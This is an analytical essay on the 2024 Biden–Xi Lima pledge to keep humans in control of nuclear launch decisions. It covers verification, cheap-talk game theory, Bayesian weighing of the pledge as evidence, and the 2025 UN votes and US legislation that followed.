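The last route, which does not involve the launch decision, is using AI to find or attack an enemy's nuclear forces. Countries put missiles on submarines and trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that AI-based intelligence may make warheads, long-range missiles and nuclear submarines much easier to locate. They also worry about autonomous weapons that could attack command centres, or the nuclear weapons themselves, especially quickly.

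Humans on both sides would still make every decision, but the analysts and engineers who built the tracking system would have changed the choices they faced. Leaders can wait to see whether an alarm is real if they believe their country's missiles can survive an attack. If they believe the enemy has found the missiles, they may think they must launch now or lose them.

An attacker would need to find nearly every launcher. If a country has 50 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of locating each one, independently of the others, the chance of locating all 50 is about 8% (0.95^50). If the chance for each launcher rises to 99%, the chance of finding them all rises to about 61%. A modest improvement in tracking could therefore make a previously hopeless first strike tempting, though this calculation ignores launchers that move between the sighting and the attack.

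It's unclear how close anyone is to such numbers. Software can only interpret what sensors pick up, and a submarine in deep water gives them little to detect. But the defender doesn't know the attacker's numbers either and may assume the worst. China has more reason to worry than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. If American tracking made Chinese leaders doubt that their missiles would survive, launching on warning would look more attractive, and they would have less time to decide.

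### Why compliance is hard to verify

Neither government can check whether the other has kept a human in control. Arms control inspectors usually have something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

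Satellites cannot show whether a human controls a nuclear command system. Two command centres could have identical buildings, computers and staff even if only one has software that requires an officer's approval before it proceeds. An inspector might find the difference in the code, but governments are unlikely to show that code to their main rivals, because it would also reveal how the country recognises an attack and perhaps how an enemy could deceive or disable the system.

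Even an inspector with full access would learn only about the software in use that day. Operators could change a setting after the visit, much as missile crews could reload their old targets under the 1998 detargeting pledge. A government could also keep a second version of the software for use in a crisis.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe what checking another country's AI model would require. The inspecting side would have to establish that the model it tested was the one in use. A secure section of a chip could run only code that both sides had approved and confirm that the model had not changed, without revealing the model itself. But existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced government, and most of the methods in the paper need years of research.

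They are more hopeful that physical inspections can make up for missing technology, given enough political will. They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These methods may work for large data centres, even government-run ones. But a nuclear command centre is probably the last place where a government would accept foreign inspectors, and an officer who described its procedures to the other side would be committing espionage.

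Testing the model would not settle the matter. Fujimoto and Benz write that researchers studying how AI models reach their outputs cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Jensen and colleagues found inconsistent answers, so one reassuring test proves little. The Lima statement concerns a person's role, so an inspector would also need to know whether the officer who approves the machine's conclusion has the time, information and standing to reject it. A government may not know that about its own officers until there is a real alarm.

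The best outside evidence of human control comes from physical arrangements, such as storing warheads apart from missiles, since no software can bring them together for a launch. Foreign intelligence services can at least estimate how many warheads are in storage, though the estimates for China are uncertain. For most of China's arsenal, separate storage is stronger evidence of human control than the sentence Xi affirmed in Lima. That evidence will weaken if China puts more of its warheads on missiles that are ready to fire.

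## Two readings of the statement and what a cheap promise can prove

Neither government can inspect the other's launch procedure, so for outsiders the Lima statement is mainly evidence about intentions. Sullivan defends the hopeful reading, which differs from the sceptical one partly over how much a promise can reveal when making it requires no sacrifice. Economists and political scientists have studied that question for decades, and their findings do not fully support either reading.

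### Sullivan's case for separability

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the pledge "may sound like diplomatic low-hanging fruit", because hardly any reasonable person wants AI in control of nuclear weapons. But he argues that no agreement with Beijing on serious security matters is easy. Chinese officials generally distrust American risk-reduction proposals, so even a harmless one has to overcome their assumption that it hides something.

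He also thinks China accepted a political disadvantage by agreeing. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security would "open daylight" between Beijing and Moscow. The United States and China were also competing openly when they reached the agreement, despite American export controls and China's suspension of arms control talks. Their relations had improved somewhat since Woodside, but hardly enough to explain it.

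In 2023 Sullivan said he had not yet seen Beijing willing to keep nuclear stability apart from the rest of the relationship. A single clear exception would refute the view that it never would. The pledge counts as an exception if a government determined to link every issue to every other would have withheld it, whether or not the pledge made anyone safer.

Sullivan is defending his own work, and Xi seems to have risked little with Russia. Xi endorsed one sentence in a bilateral meeting and did not have to vote against Moscow. Sullivan mentions no Russian retaliation or complaint. In February 2026 he told PBS that the pledge was "relatively low hanging fruit", though he still thought it showed that "these kinds of agreements are possible". This is compatible with his earlier description if the content was easy to accept but the politics made agreement difficult.

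### The case that the pledge was free

Several people have each made part of the sceptical case. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staffer, predicted just before the Woodside summit that any agreement with China "really is gonna be low-hanging fruit", given the tensions. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), which quoted him, also reported that China had shown signs of being willing to renounce AI in nuclear command. The 2024 statement, made a year later, fit Wang's prediction.

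The main sceptical argument is that neither government gave up a capability it wanted. Sullivan saw no imminent risk of either country handing its weapons to AI, and Biden only restated existing American policy. Xi probably had no wish to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons either, because a leader who has spent years gathering authority has little reason to give that decision to a machine. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan described a "deeper consolidation of power" under Xi.

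In November 2023, while Biden and Xi were meeting at Woodside, Senator Edward Markey argued that nothing Xi told Biden would be binding (The Washington Times, 2023). He and Representative Ted Lieu wanted a law to keep a human involved in decisions about nuclear war, whatever the two presidents agreed.

The Center for AI Policy welcomed the Lima statement but saw no incentive for any government to agree not to deploy autonomous conventional weapons. Doing so would mean giving up faster reactions, which can give an army a decisive advantage without the same consequences as nuclear automation. In their statement, the presidents called only for prudence in other military uses of AI, which fits this analysis.

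These points suggest a selection effect. If two governments choose, from all the risks of AI, the one on which neither has to change anything, their agreement reflects how they chose the topic and does not show that they could set their rivalry aside on one that required change. This is a better argument than the complaint that the pledge was not binding, because many non-binding promises are hard to keep.

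### When costless talk carries information

A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) adds that the listener cannot verify it. The Lima statement nearly meets all three conditions.

Farrell and Rabin say it is a confusion to call such a message worthless, because the reaction to it may matter a great deal to the sender even if sending it does not. They imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

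According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), talk can reveal everything the speaker knows when speaker and listener want the same thing, but it can reveal nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The United States and China fall between these extremes because both want to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but each wants an advantage over the other in most other respects.

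Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between and found that a speaker whose interests partly differ from the listener's can still tell the truth, but only vaguely. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government's real willingness to keep nuclear risk out of its other quarrels is a number between 0 and 1 that only that government knows. Its rival thinks all values are equally likely and acts on its best guess.

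Suppose also that the government wants its rival to overestimate its willingness by 0.1, which would earn it some goodwill. It does not want a much larger overestimate, because the rival would then make requests it would have to refuse. An exact claim is not credible, because a government whose willingness is 0.5 would say 0.6, and the rival would learn to subtract the exaggeration.

Now suppose the government can send only two messages, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. A rival that hears "low" guesses 0.15, the middle of that range, and a rival that hears "high" guesses 0.65. A government at 0.25 wants its rival to guess 0.35. The truthful message, "low", leads to a guess 0.20 below that target, and the only possible lie, "high", leads to a guess 0.30 above it, so the government does best by telling the truth.

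The dividing line in this example lies at 0.5 minus twice the desired exaggeration. As the desired exaggeration grows, the "high" range covers more cases and the message means less. Once the exaggeration reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero, every government says "high", and the rival can ignore it. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

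This gives a more charitable explanation for the Lima statement's vagueness. Beijing could honestly affirm human control as a general principle while refusing to say which officers exercise it or how many minutes they have. If pressed for precision, Beijing might have given a false answer or none. The model shows that a vague promise can be honest, but it can't establish that this one was.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) applies similar reasoning to adversaries in a crisis. A state that comes to see another as hostile may arm, look for allies or even strike first, so each side has reason to care about the impression it makes. In Trager's model, cheap talk between adversaries can therefore change what they believe about each other's intentions. This may also apply to the Lima statement, because a flat Chinese refusal to rule out automated launches could have led American planners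 to prepare for them. But the two countries were not close to war in November 2024, so the statement probably had less effect than a message in a crisis would.

### A promise that both honest and dishonest players make

The most serious theoretical objection to the hopeful reading comes from Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin present his example as a game between two hunters, who each decide in the morning whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. Each cell of the table lists the first hunter's payoff, then the second's.

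| | Second hunter cooperates (stag) | Second hunter defects (rabbits) |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter cooperates (stag) | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| First hunter defects (rabbits) | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both expect cooperation, neither wants to deviate, because 9 is better than 8. If both expect defection, neither wants to deviate either, because 7 is better than 0. Cooperation is the better outcome but also the riskier choice. If *p* is the probability that the other hunter cooperates, cooperating pays only when

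9*p* > 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 7/8

A hunter therefore needs to be nearly 90% sure of the other before going after the stag.

Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate in this game gives neither player any information about what the other will do. A hunter who has already decided to catch rabbits gets 8 if the other goes after the stag, but only 7 if the other hunts rabbits too, because then they compete. He therefore gains if the other believes his promise to hunt stag, and so does a hunter who means it. Both will make the promise, so the listener can't use it to tell them apart.

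The same problem affects the Lima statement. A government that secretly planned to automate its launches would still want its rival to keep people in charge, because the rival's machine might fire by mistake. It would therefore gladly affirm the need for human control.

The rest of the game fits less well. A hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing, but a country that keeps human control while its rival automates does not obviously lose by doing so. It faces a more dangerous rival, but automating its own launch decision would not reduce that danger. On these assumptions, each government would keep humans in charge whatever the other did. The pledge would then be easy to honour and largely unnecessary, which is close to what the sceptics believe.

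Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but doubt his conclusion. They call the promise "self-committing" because a hunter who thinks the other believes the promise will want to keep it, since a payoff of 9 is better than 8. Talk can lead both hunters to expect cooperation, and once they do, cooperating is in their interest. Farrell and Rabin suspect that in practice talk would "do a good deal" to help the hunters cooperate.

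Charness tested this suspicion in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played for small sums. In some sessions, one player in each pair could send a written message with their intended move. One version of the game used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Both players cooperated in 86% of rounds with a message and 17% of rounds without one, so the promise clearly carried information for these players.

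Charness also found two situations in which promises worked much less well. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did. Pairs cooperated in 2% of rounds. In a slightly altered version of the hunters' game, pairs cooperated in 88% of rounds when the sender wrote the message before choosing a move, but in only 38% when the sender had to choose first. That was still above the 13% without messages, but results in the choose-first sessions varied greatly from group to group, and the difference was not statistically significant under Charness's most cautious test.

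Both leaders gave their word in Lima, whereas Charness let only one player speak. Clark, Kay and Sefton studied two-way promises in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997) and found more support for Aumann. According to Charness, when both players in Clark, Kay and Sefton's experiment had announced cooperation, they followed through only half the time in a game of Aumann's type, but 96% of the time in a similar game where a defector gained nothing from misleading the other player.

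The experiments suggest two questions to ask about a promise, although students playing for a few dollars are a poor model of nuclear-armed governments. The first is whether the speaker has already decided what to do. Both governments had command systems in place when they promised to "maintain" human control, which resembles the weaker, choose-first arrangement. But they still had many decisions to make about future software, which a promise might influence. The second question is whether a government would gain by breaking the promise even if its rival kept it. It probably would not for launch decisions, but it might for many other uses of AI.

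### What a costly signal would look like

A costly signal is an act or promise that would be too burdensome for a state that didn't mean it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. Leaders can sink costs by taking on a burden in advance, such as by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for abandoning.

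Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. A signal reveals what a government already wants, while a commitment changes what it will want to do later. Someone could believe that Xi sincerely favoured human control in 2024 and still doubt that the statement would restrain him, or a successor, in 2034.

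The Lima statement took almost nothing to make except officials' time. It constrained leaders slightly, because any leader who openly automated the launch decision would contradict a published statement. But the wording was weak, Biden was about to leave office, and Xi does not face voters. The law that Markey and Lieu proposed would constrain an American president more firmly, since a president cannot repeal a law alone.

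A government that wasn't serious would be reluctant to take several other steps. China could agree to keep most of its warheads apart from their missiles and let the United States check. Either country could admit inspectors to a warning centre, though that is very unlikely. More realistically, Beijing could continue talks on nuclear risk after an American arms sale to Taiwan. China would keep all its weapons but give up a form of pressure that it used in July 2024.

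Even costly signals are not proof. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, because they would lose too much if someone challenged the bluff. Fearon admits that real leaders sometimes do bluff, and calls this a puzzle.

### Why compliance with an easy promise says little

A long record of compliance with the Lima statement, which its supporters might hope to cite one day, could be misleading. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties even without the threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters.

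Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. If a district cuts rehearsals by three-quarters and its orchestra still makes few mistakes, the orchestra may have switched to easier music, so the result doesn't show that rehearsals are a waste of money. States similarly choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

The equivalent of musical difficulty is an agreement's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side threatens to punish cheating for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even a threat to punish forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

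They find a similar pattern in arms control. The first SALT agreement, of 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, also had the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

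The 1987 missile treaty is a possible exception, because it was deep and states mostly complied with it without an enforcement body. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it because the Soviet Union was changing so fast that nobody can say what it would have done without the treaty. Their hesitation is fair, but it also makes their theory harder to refute.

The Lima statement requires nothing of the United States beyond its 2022 policy. It probably changes little or nothing for China either, though outsiders can't observe what Beijing would have done without it. If people still control launches in both countries in twenty years, it will be mostly because both governments would have kept them in control anyway. The old non-targeting and "cannot be won" pledges survived for much the same reason.

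Downs and colleagues object to treating shallow agreements as a model for deeper ones, not to shallow agreements themselves. Their argument applies only where states are tempted to cheat. If neither government wants an automated launch system, a pledge without inspectors may be enough. It would still be a poor guide to a treaty limiting something both governments want.

### How far one sentence should move a belief

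Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a rough sense of how much the Lima statement should count. The numbers below are invented. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the two governments can keep AI risks separate from their other quarrels. The observer thinks they would probably make the statement if the risks are separable, with a probability of 0.9. But the statement is easy to make, so the probability is 0.6 even if the risks are not separable. After the statement, the observer's belief in separability should be

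(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

The statement counts as evidence, but it moves the belief only from 0.50 to 0.60.

Now suppose one of the governments does something costly, such as continuing nuclear talks through a dispute over Taiwan. The observer gives this a probability of 0.5 if risks are separable and 0.05 if they are not. Starting from 0.60, the belief rises to

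(0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.32 ≈ 0.94

The act that required a sacrifice was less likely than the statement, whether or not the risks are separable. But it is much stronger evidence that they are separable, because separability makes the act ten times as likely and the statement only one and a half times as likely.

A failure to agree would have been more informative than the agreement was, because agreement was likely either way. With the same numbers, the probability of no statement is 0.1 if risks are separable and 0.4 if they are not, so a final refusal would have lowered the probability that they are separable from 0.50 to 0.20. Strictly, someone who counts Lima as evidence should also count the missing pledge at Woodside. Treating the two summits as separate tests would leave the probability of separable risks at about 0.27. This is surely too low, because most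 negotiations that end in agreement include some refusals along the way.

Sullivan and the sceptics in effect disagree about the first pair of probabilities. The table shows three versions, each starting from even odds and followed by the same costly act.

| View of the statement | Probability if separable | Probability if not | Belief after the statement | Belief after a costly act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
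| Original example | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Sceptic: almost any two governments would have agreed | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Sullivan: hard to get, and harder still from a government that links everything | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The difficulty of the negotiations does not by itself help Sullivan's case. If general distrust made agreement half as likely on both assumptions, the ratio would stay the same and so would the result. He needs an obstacle that would have stopped a government that links every issue but would not have stopped a government that keeps them separate. The suspended arms control talks are his best candidate. A government that had cut off those talks over Taiwan could easily have withheld the pledge for the same reason, but it made the pledge anyway. The distance from Russia is less useful because it could have deterred either type of government.

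The last column matters more than the dispute over Lima. After one convincing act that requires a real sacrifice, all three observers end up above 0.9, almost regardless of how much the original sentence impressed them. The calculation assumes that the act is independent evidence. If the statement and the act both came from the same brief improvement in relations, the observer should give them less weight.

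### Separable from what?

People who argue about separability often mean different things by it. A government might keep AI risk separate from diplomatic tensions, so that talks on it continue when the two countries fall out over Taiwan, spying or trade. Or it might keep AI risk separate from the competition over AI power, which would mean accepting a limit on a system that could give it an advantage. A government could easily keep talking during a dispute and still refuse such a limit.

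The Lima statement is mainly evidence about separability from the diplomatic mood, because Biden and Xi agreed on it despite their other quarrels. The invented numbers above apply only to that kind of separability. The two leaders did not agree to make, train or deploy any AI system more slowly, and an automated launch system would not have helped either country win the competition over AI power. The statement was therefore about equally likely whether or not separability from that competition holds, and an observer who started at 0.50 on that question should stay close to 0.50.

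Sullivan does not really claim more than this. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he describes the Biden administration's approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it does not turn into conflict. He calls competition "a chronic condition" of the relationship and doubts that any grand bargain could end it. He also wants the United States to stay ahead in the most advanced AI. When the interviewer asked whether stability would require both countries to stop pursuing strategic dominance, Sullivan said that his answer would sound "a little bit evasive" and that it was too soon for explicit declarations. His position is consistent, but it leaves the harder form of separability untested.

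Sullivan's 2026 article gives several reasons, besides the difficulty of verification, why limits on AI would be harder than a pledge on nuclear launches. A model that speeds up medical research may also help someone design a weapon, so the line between civilian and military use is much less clear than for nuclear technology. In the United States, competing private companies develop AI, and experts disagree about how fast it will advance. None of these problems came up in Lima, because the presidents did not try to limit AI itself.

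Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty capping the computing power used to train AI. If no country could switch off another's data centres, the great powers' main reason to comply would be the damage that cheating would do to their reputations. The Lima statement relies on reputation too, but the two governments have almost no temptation to break it. A cap on training would require a government to hold back while it suspected that its rival was secretly going ahead. That is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma in which Charness's players broke nine promises out of ten.

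Finke also gives some reason for hope. Many governments accepted international nuclear inspections that they might otherwise have considered too expensive or an intrusion on their sovereignty, because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. If Washington and Beijing came to fear advanced AI as much, they might accept similar expense or intrusion. On this view, separability depends partly on how frightened both governments are. Most people already fear a machine starting a nuclear war, so the Lima statement could not show whether the two governments were equally worried about anything else.

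### What each reading predicts

The two readings lead to different expectations for the years after 2024, though they overlap more than their supporters might like.

| Possible later event | If AI risk is separable from the diplomatic mood | If the pledge was merely free |
|---|---|---|
| Later leaders repeat the sentence | Likely | Likely |
| Officials define human control or start a regular exchange about it | Likely within a few years | Unlikely |
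| AI talks continue through a serious dispute over Taiwan or chips | Likely | Unlikely, because one side would suspend them |
| One government accepts a limit on an AI capability it wants | Uncertain, because this also requires separability from the competition over AI power | Very unlikely |
| A government openly automates its launch decision | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Repeating the sentence is therefore weak evidence for Sullivan's view, since it is no harder to say a second time. Silence would also be weak evidence against his view, because a new American president might drop the subject simply because a predecessor had raised it, without changing any policy on nuclear command. New AI talks would be slightly stronger evidence for it, especially if officials had to prepare for them and meet again, but the Geneva meeting of 2024 showed how little such talks can achieve.

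The test in the third row is the most useful one that might realistically occur. Both governments would have to attend a meeting on AI risk even though relations had recently worsened, for example over a large arms sale to Taiwan or a new round of chip controls. Neither country would have to give up a weapon or reveal a secret.

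## Whether the pledge was carried forward, December 2024 to April 2026

Biden left office nine weeks after Lima. There is no public sign that either government broke the pledge over the next fifteen months, but neither seems to have built on it. The United States kept the principle of human control in its law and policy. It voted against a UN General Assembly resolution asking nuclear-armed states to explain how they apply that principle, and China abstained.

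### Congress writes a rule into the defence act

On 23 December 2024 Biden signed the annual defence act, which includes a short provision, Section 1638, on AI in nuclear forces. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the provision with the policy that Biden and Xi had just affirmed, but the Lima statement probably did not cause it. The advocacy group Encode describes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* how it worked on the provision with the armed services committees of both houses. The House committee released the final bill only three weeks after Lima, so most of that work was presumably done before the statement.

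Congress made it American policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI must not interfere with the weapons' operation, with checks on whether an order is genuine, or with the requirement for "positive human actions" when the president decides on nuclear use.

Section 1638 covers a different step from the Lima statement. Congress assumed that the president decides, and worried about how others carry out the decision. Having machines relay a president's order and fire the missiles without crews would be compatible with the Lima statement but would go against Section 1638. Neither text directly addresses a warning system that misleads the president, and Encode notes that the American policy allows AI in early warning.

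The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described the provision as keeping nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", which overstates what it requires. An officer who turns a key on command, without knowing why or having time to ask, has taken a positive action, but few people would call that meaningful control. Encode's claim that the provision was the first American policy on AI in nuclear command is also too strong, since the Pentagon had adopted its own rule in 2022.

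Section 1638 states a policy but includes no ban, penalty or inspection, so it falls short of the law that Markey and Lieu wanted. Its main advantage is that a new administration cannot undo it alone, whereas it could undo the Pentagon's nuclear review or a presidential memorandum. The American rule therefore became slightly firmer after Lima, although China gained no new way to verify it.

Trump signed the next defence act in December 2025. LawAI, a legal research institute, identified five of the act's AI provisions as especially important. They cover a steering committee on the future of AI, the assessment of AI models, test environments, security rules for suppliers and waivers for autonomous weapons. None is specifically about nuclear command, though other parts of the act may address it.

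### A UN resolution that quotes the Lima statement

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments about a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. It introduced the text on 30 October in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject.

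The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the Lima statement and urges other states to make "similar explicit declarations". It also places Biden and Xi's affirmation in the context of military AI, which their sentence left out. The next paragraph quotes the broader promise of human control over actions that inform and execute a decision. It attributes that promise to France and Britain alone, although the United States had made it with them in 2022.

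The Assembly then went well beyond the Lima statement. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, as well as of the decision to use the weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this control, and to state that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to tell other governments, voluntarily and as far as national security allows, how they put these policies into practice. The Assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

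The resolution is not legally binding, but its requests closely match the gaps in the Lima statement. It gave both governments a chance to start filling those gaps in a forum that neither controlled.

### How the nuclear powers voted

The First Committee approved the text on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

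No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. Six of the nine opposed it, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singapore research school, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mexico had softened the text to win wider support. Egypt voted for it but regretted that it had become less ambitious and that nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

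In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), which the French delegate read out on 31 October, **the United States, Britain and France** objected that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their own commitment to human control over critical actions.

The lack of attention to AI's benefits is a weak reason for voting no. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about how AI could improve nuclear safety, but both voted yes. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, had a similar concern about balance and abstained. Mexico had even included a paragraph on using AI to help verify disarmament.

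The resolution's practical requests are a more likely obstacle. The three allies' own formula requires them to keep people involved only in "critical" actions, and each ally decides which actions those are. The Assembly asked for human control over whole systems and for published policies. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers opposed the resolution because even a non-binding text can create expectations about their conduct. That would explain why the three governments voted against the resolution even though they had already accepted its principle.

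**Russia** announced its no vote the day before the vote and urged other delegations to join it. Its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments do not agree on what AI or human control means, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He argued that this would leave any commitment open to many interpretations. He also objected to separating AI in nuclear command from strategic stability as a whole, and wanted nuclear-armed states to lead such discussions.

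The complaint about definitions is fair, and it applies equally to the Lima statement. But Mexico was asking governments to work towards common understandings, so the lack of definitions was also a good reason to support its text. The objection to separate treatment matters more for the hopeful reading of Lima, because Russia was refusing on principle to settle one AI risk apart from the larger nuclear relationship.

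**China** abstained. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers, which could mean the complaint about timing, the one about benefits, or both. China's comments on a Japanese disarmament resolution, recorded in the same transcript as Russia's, suggest another motive. Its delegate opposed uniform standards of nuclear transparency and argued that states with different arsenals and security needs should decide for themselves what to disclose. Mexico's request for information was voluntary, but it would still have pressed China to describe a command system it prefers to keep secret.

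By abstaining, China at least avoided voting against a text that quoted its own president with approval. The abstention is less consistent with an arms control statement from the same autumn, in which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for a stronger First Committee. In its other 2025 papers, on no first use and military AI, China proposed commitments that would be harder for Washington to accept.

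An abstention did not necessarily mean that a state rejected human control. India's delegate told the committee that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons. India abstained because it thought the concepts needed more discussion and that AI might improve nuclear command.

### What the Trump administration kept

The joint statement of 31 October shows that the Trump administration kept the US commitment to human control. The statement used the broader allied wording of 2022, so in substance the United States was still promising more than Biden had affirmed with Xi.

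But the three allies did not mention the Lima statement. That may be because Britain and France had no part in it, so the omission alone is not evidence that Trump had dropped the pledge. A separate American statement on 3 November is slightly stronger evidence. The US delegate blamed China and Russia for the lack of progress on disarmament, saying they "have not engaged in meaningful arms control", and accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War. The delegate did not mention the Lima statement as even a small exception.

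The United States did pass up a chance to disown the pledge. UN delegations can request a separate vote on any paragraph of a draft resolution. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the United States among four countries that requested such votes on Mexico's text. The votes covered a paragraph about AI's technical flaws and the plan to discuss the subject again in 2026, but not the paragraph that quotes Biden and Xi. Perhaps the United States still accepted the Lima statement, or perhaps it did not care about one paragraph of a preamble.

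Britain and France voted the same way as the United States on Mexico's text, and a Democratic administration might have done so too, so that vote does not show that Trump had changed American nuclear policy. The vote on a second resolution, on military AI in general, is clearer evidence of a change. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but in December 2025 it was one of five countries to vote against, while 167 voted in favour. Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. Klare quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

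So the administration was hostile to international rules on military AI, but not to human control of nuclear weapons. It could still have agreed to another two-country statement like the one in Lima, but was much less likely to accept the definitions and reporting that might have made such a statement more useful.

### The summit in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit on military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Geopolitechs newsletter relaying a Beijing Daily report, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not.

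Support had shrunk since the 2024 Seoul summit, where about 60 of nearly 100 participants endorsed the document. The most important part of that decline was the loss of US support. The United States and China had both joined the vague call to action in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the more specific text in Seoul. In A Coruña, neither country endorsed the document.

Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang thought the United States feared that international rules would slow its military use of AI and erode its lead. This account agrees with what the American delegation had told the UN three months earlier, though a Chinese newspaper has reasons to portray American motives unfavorably.

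China's refusal fits its record of declining the Seoul document and abstaining in New York. Beijing may have accepted the Lima statement because it was a promise between equals or because it was narrowly worded, and the refusal is compatible with both explanations.

### AI diplomacy beside the trade war

The disputes over tariffs and chips shifted sharply several times in the same period. The table lists these shifts alongside the main events in AI and nuclear diplomacy.

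| Date | Trade, chips and Taiwan | AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Washington tightens chip controls; China bans exports of gallium and germanium to the United States | Biden signs Section 1638 into law |
| February to April 2025 | Tariffs climb to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones; Washington restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | |
| May to August 2025 | The two sides cut tariffs under a truce; Washington agrees to allow H20 sales again | Mexico begins consultations on its UN text |
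| September to mid-October 2025 | Washington widens its export controls, China widens its own on rare earths, and Trump threatens another 100% tariff | |
| 30 and 31 October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea | The United States votes against Mexico's text in committee |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200; Washington announces about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan | The Assembly adopts the text, with the United States opposed and China abstaining |
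| February 2026 | The Busan truce continues | Neither government signs the A Coruña declaration |

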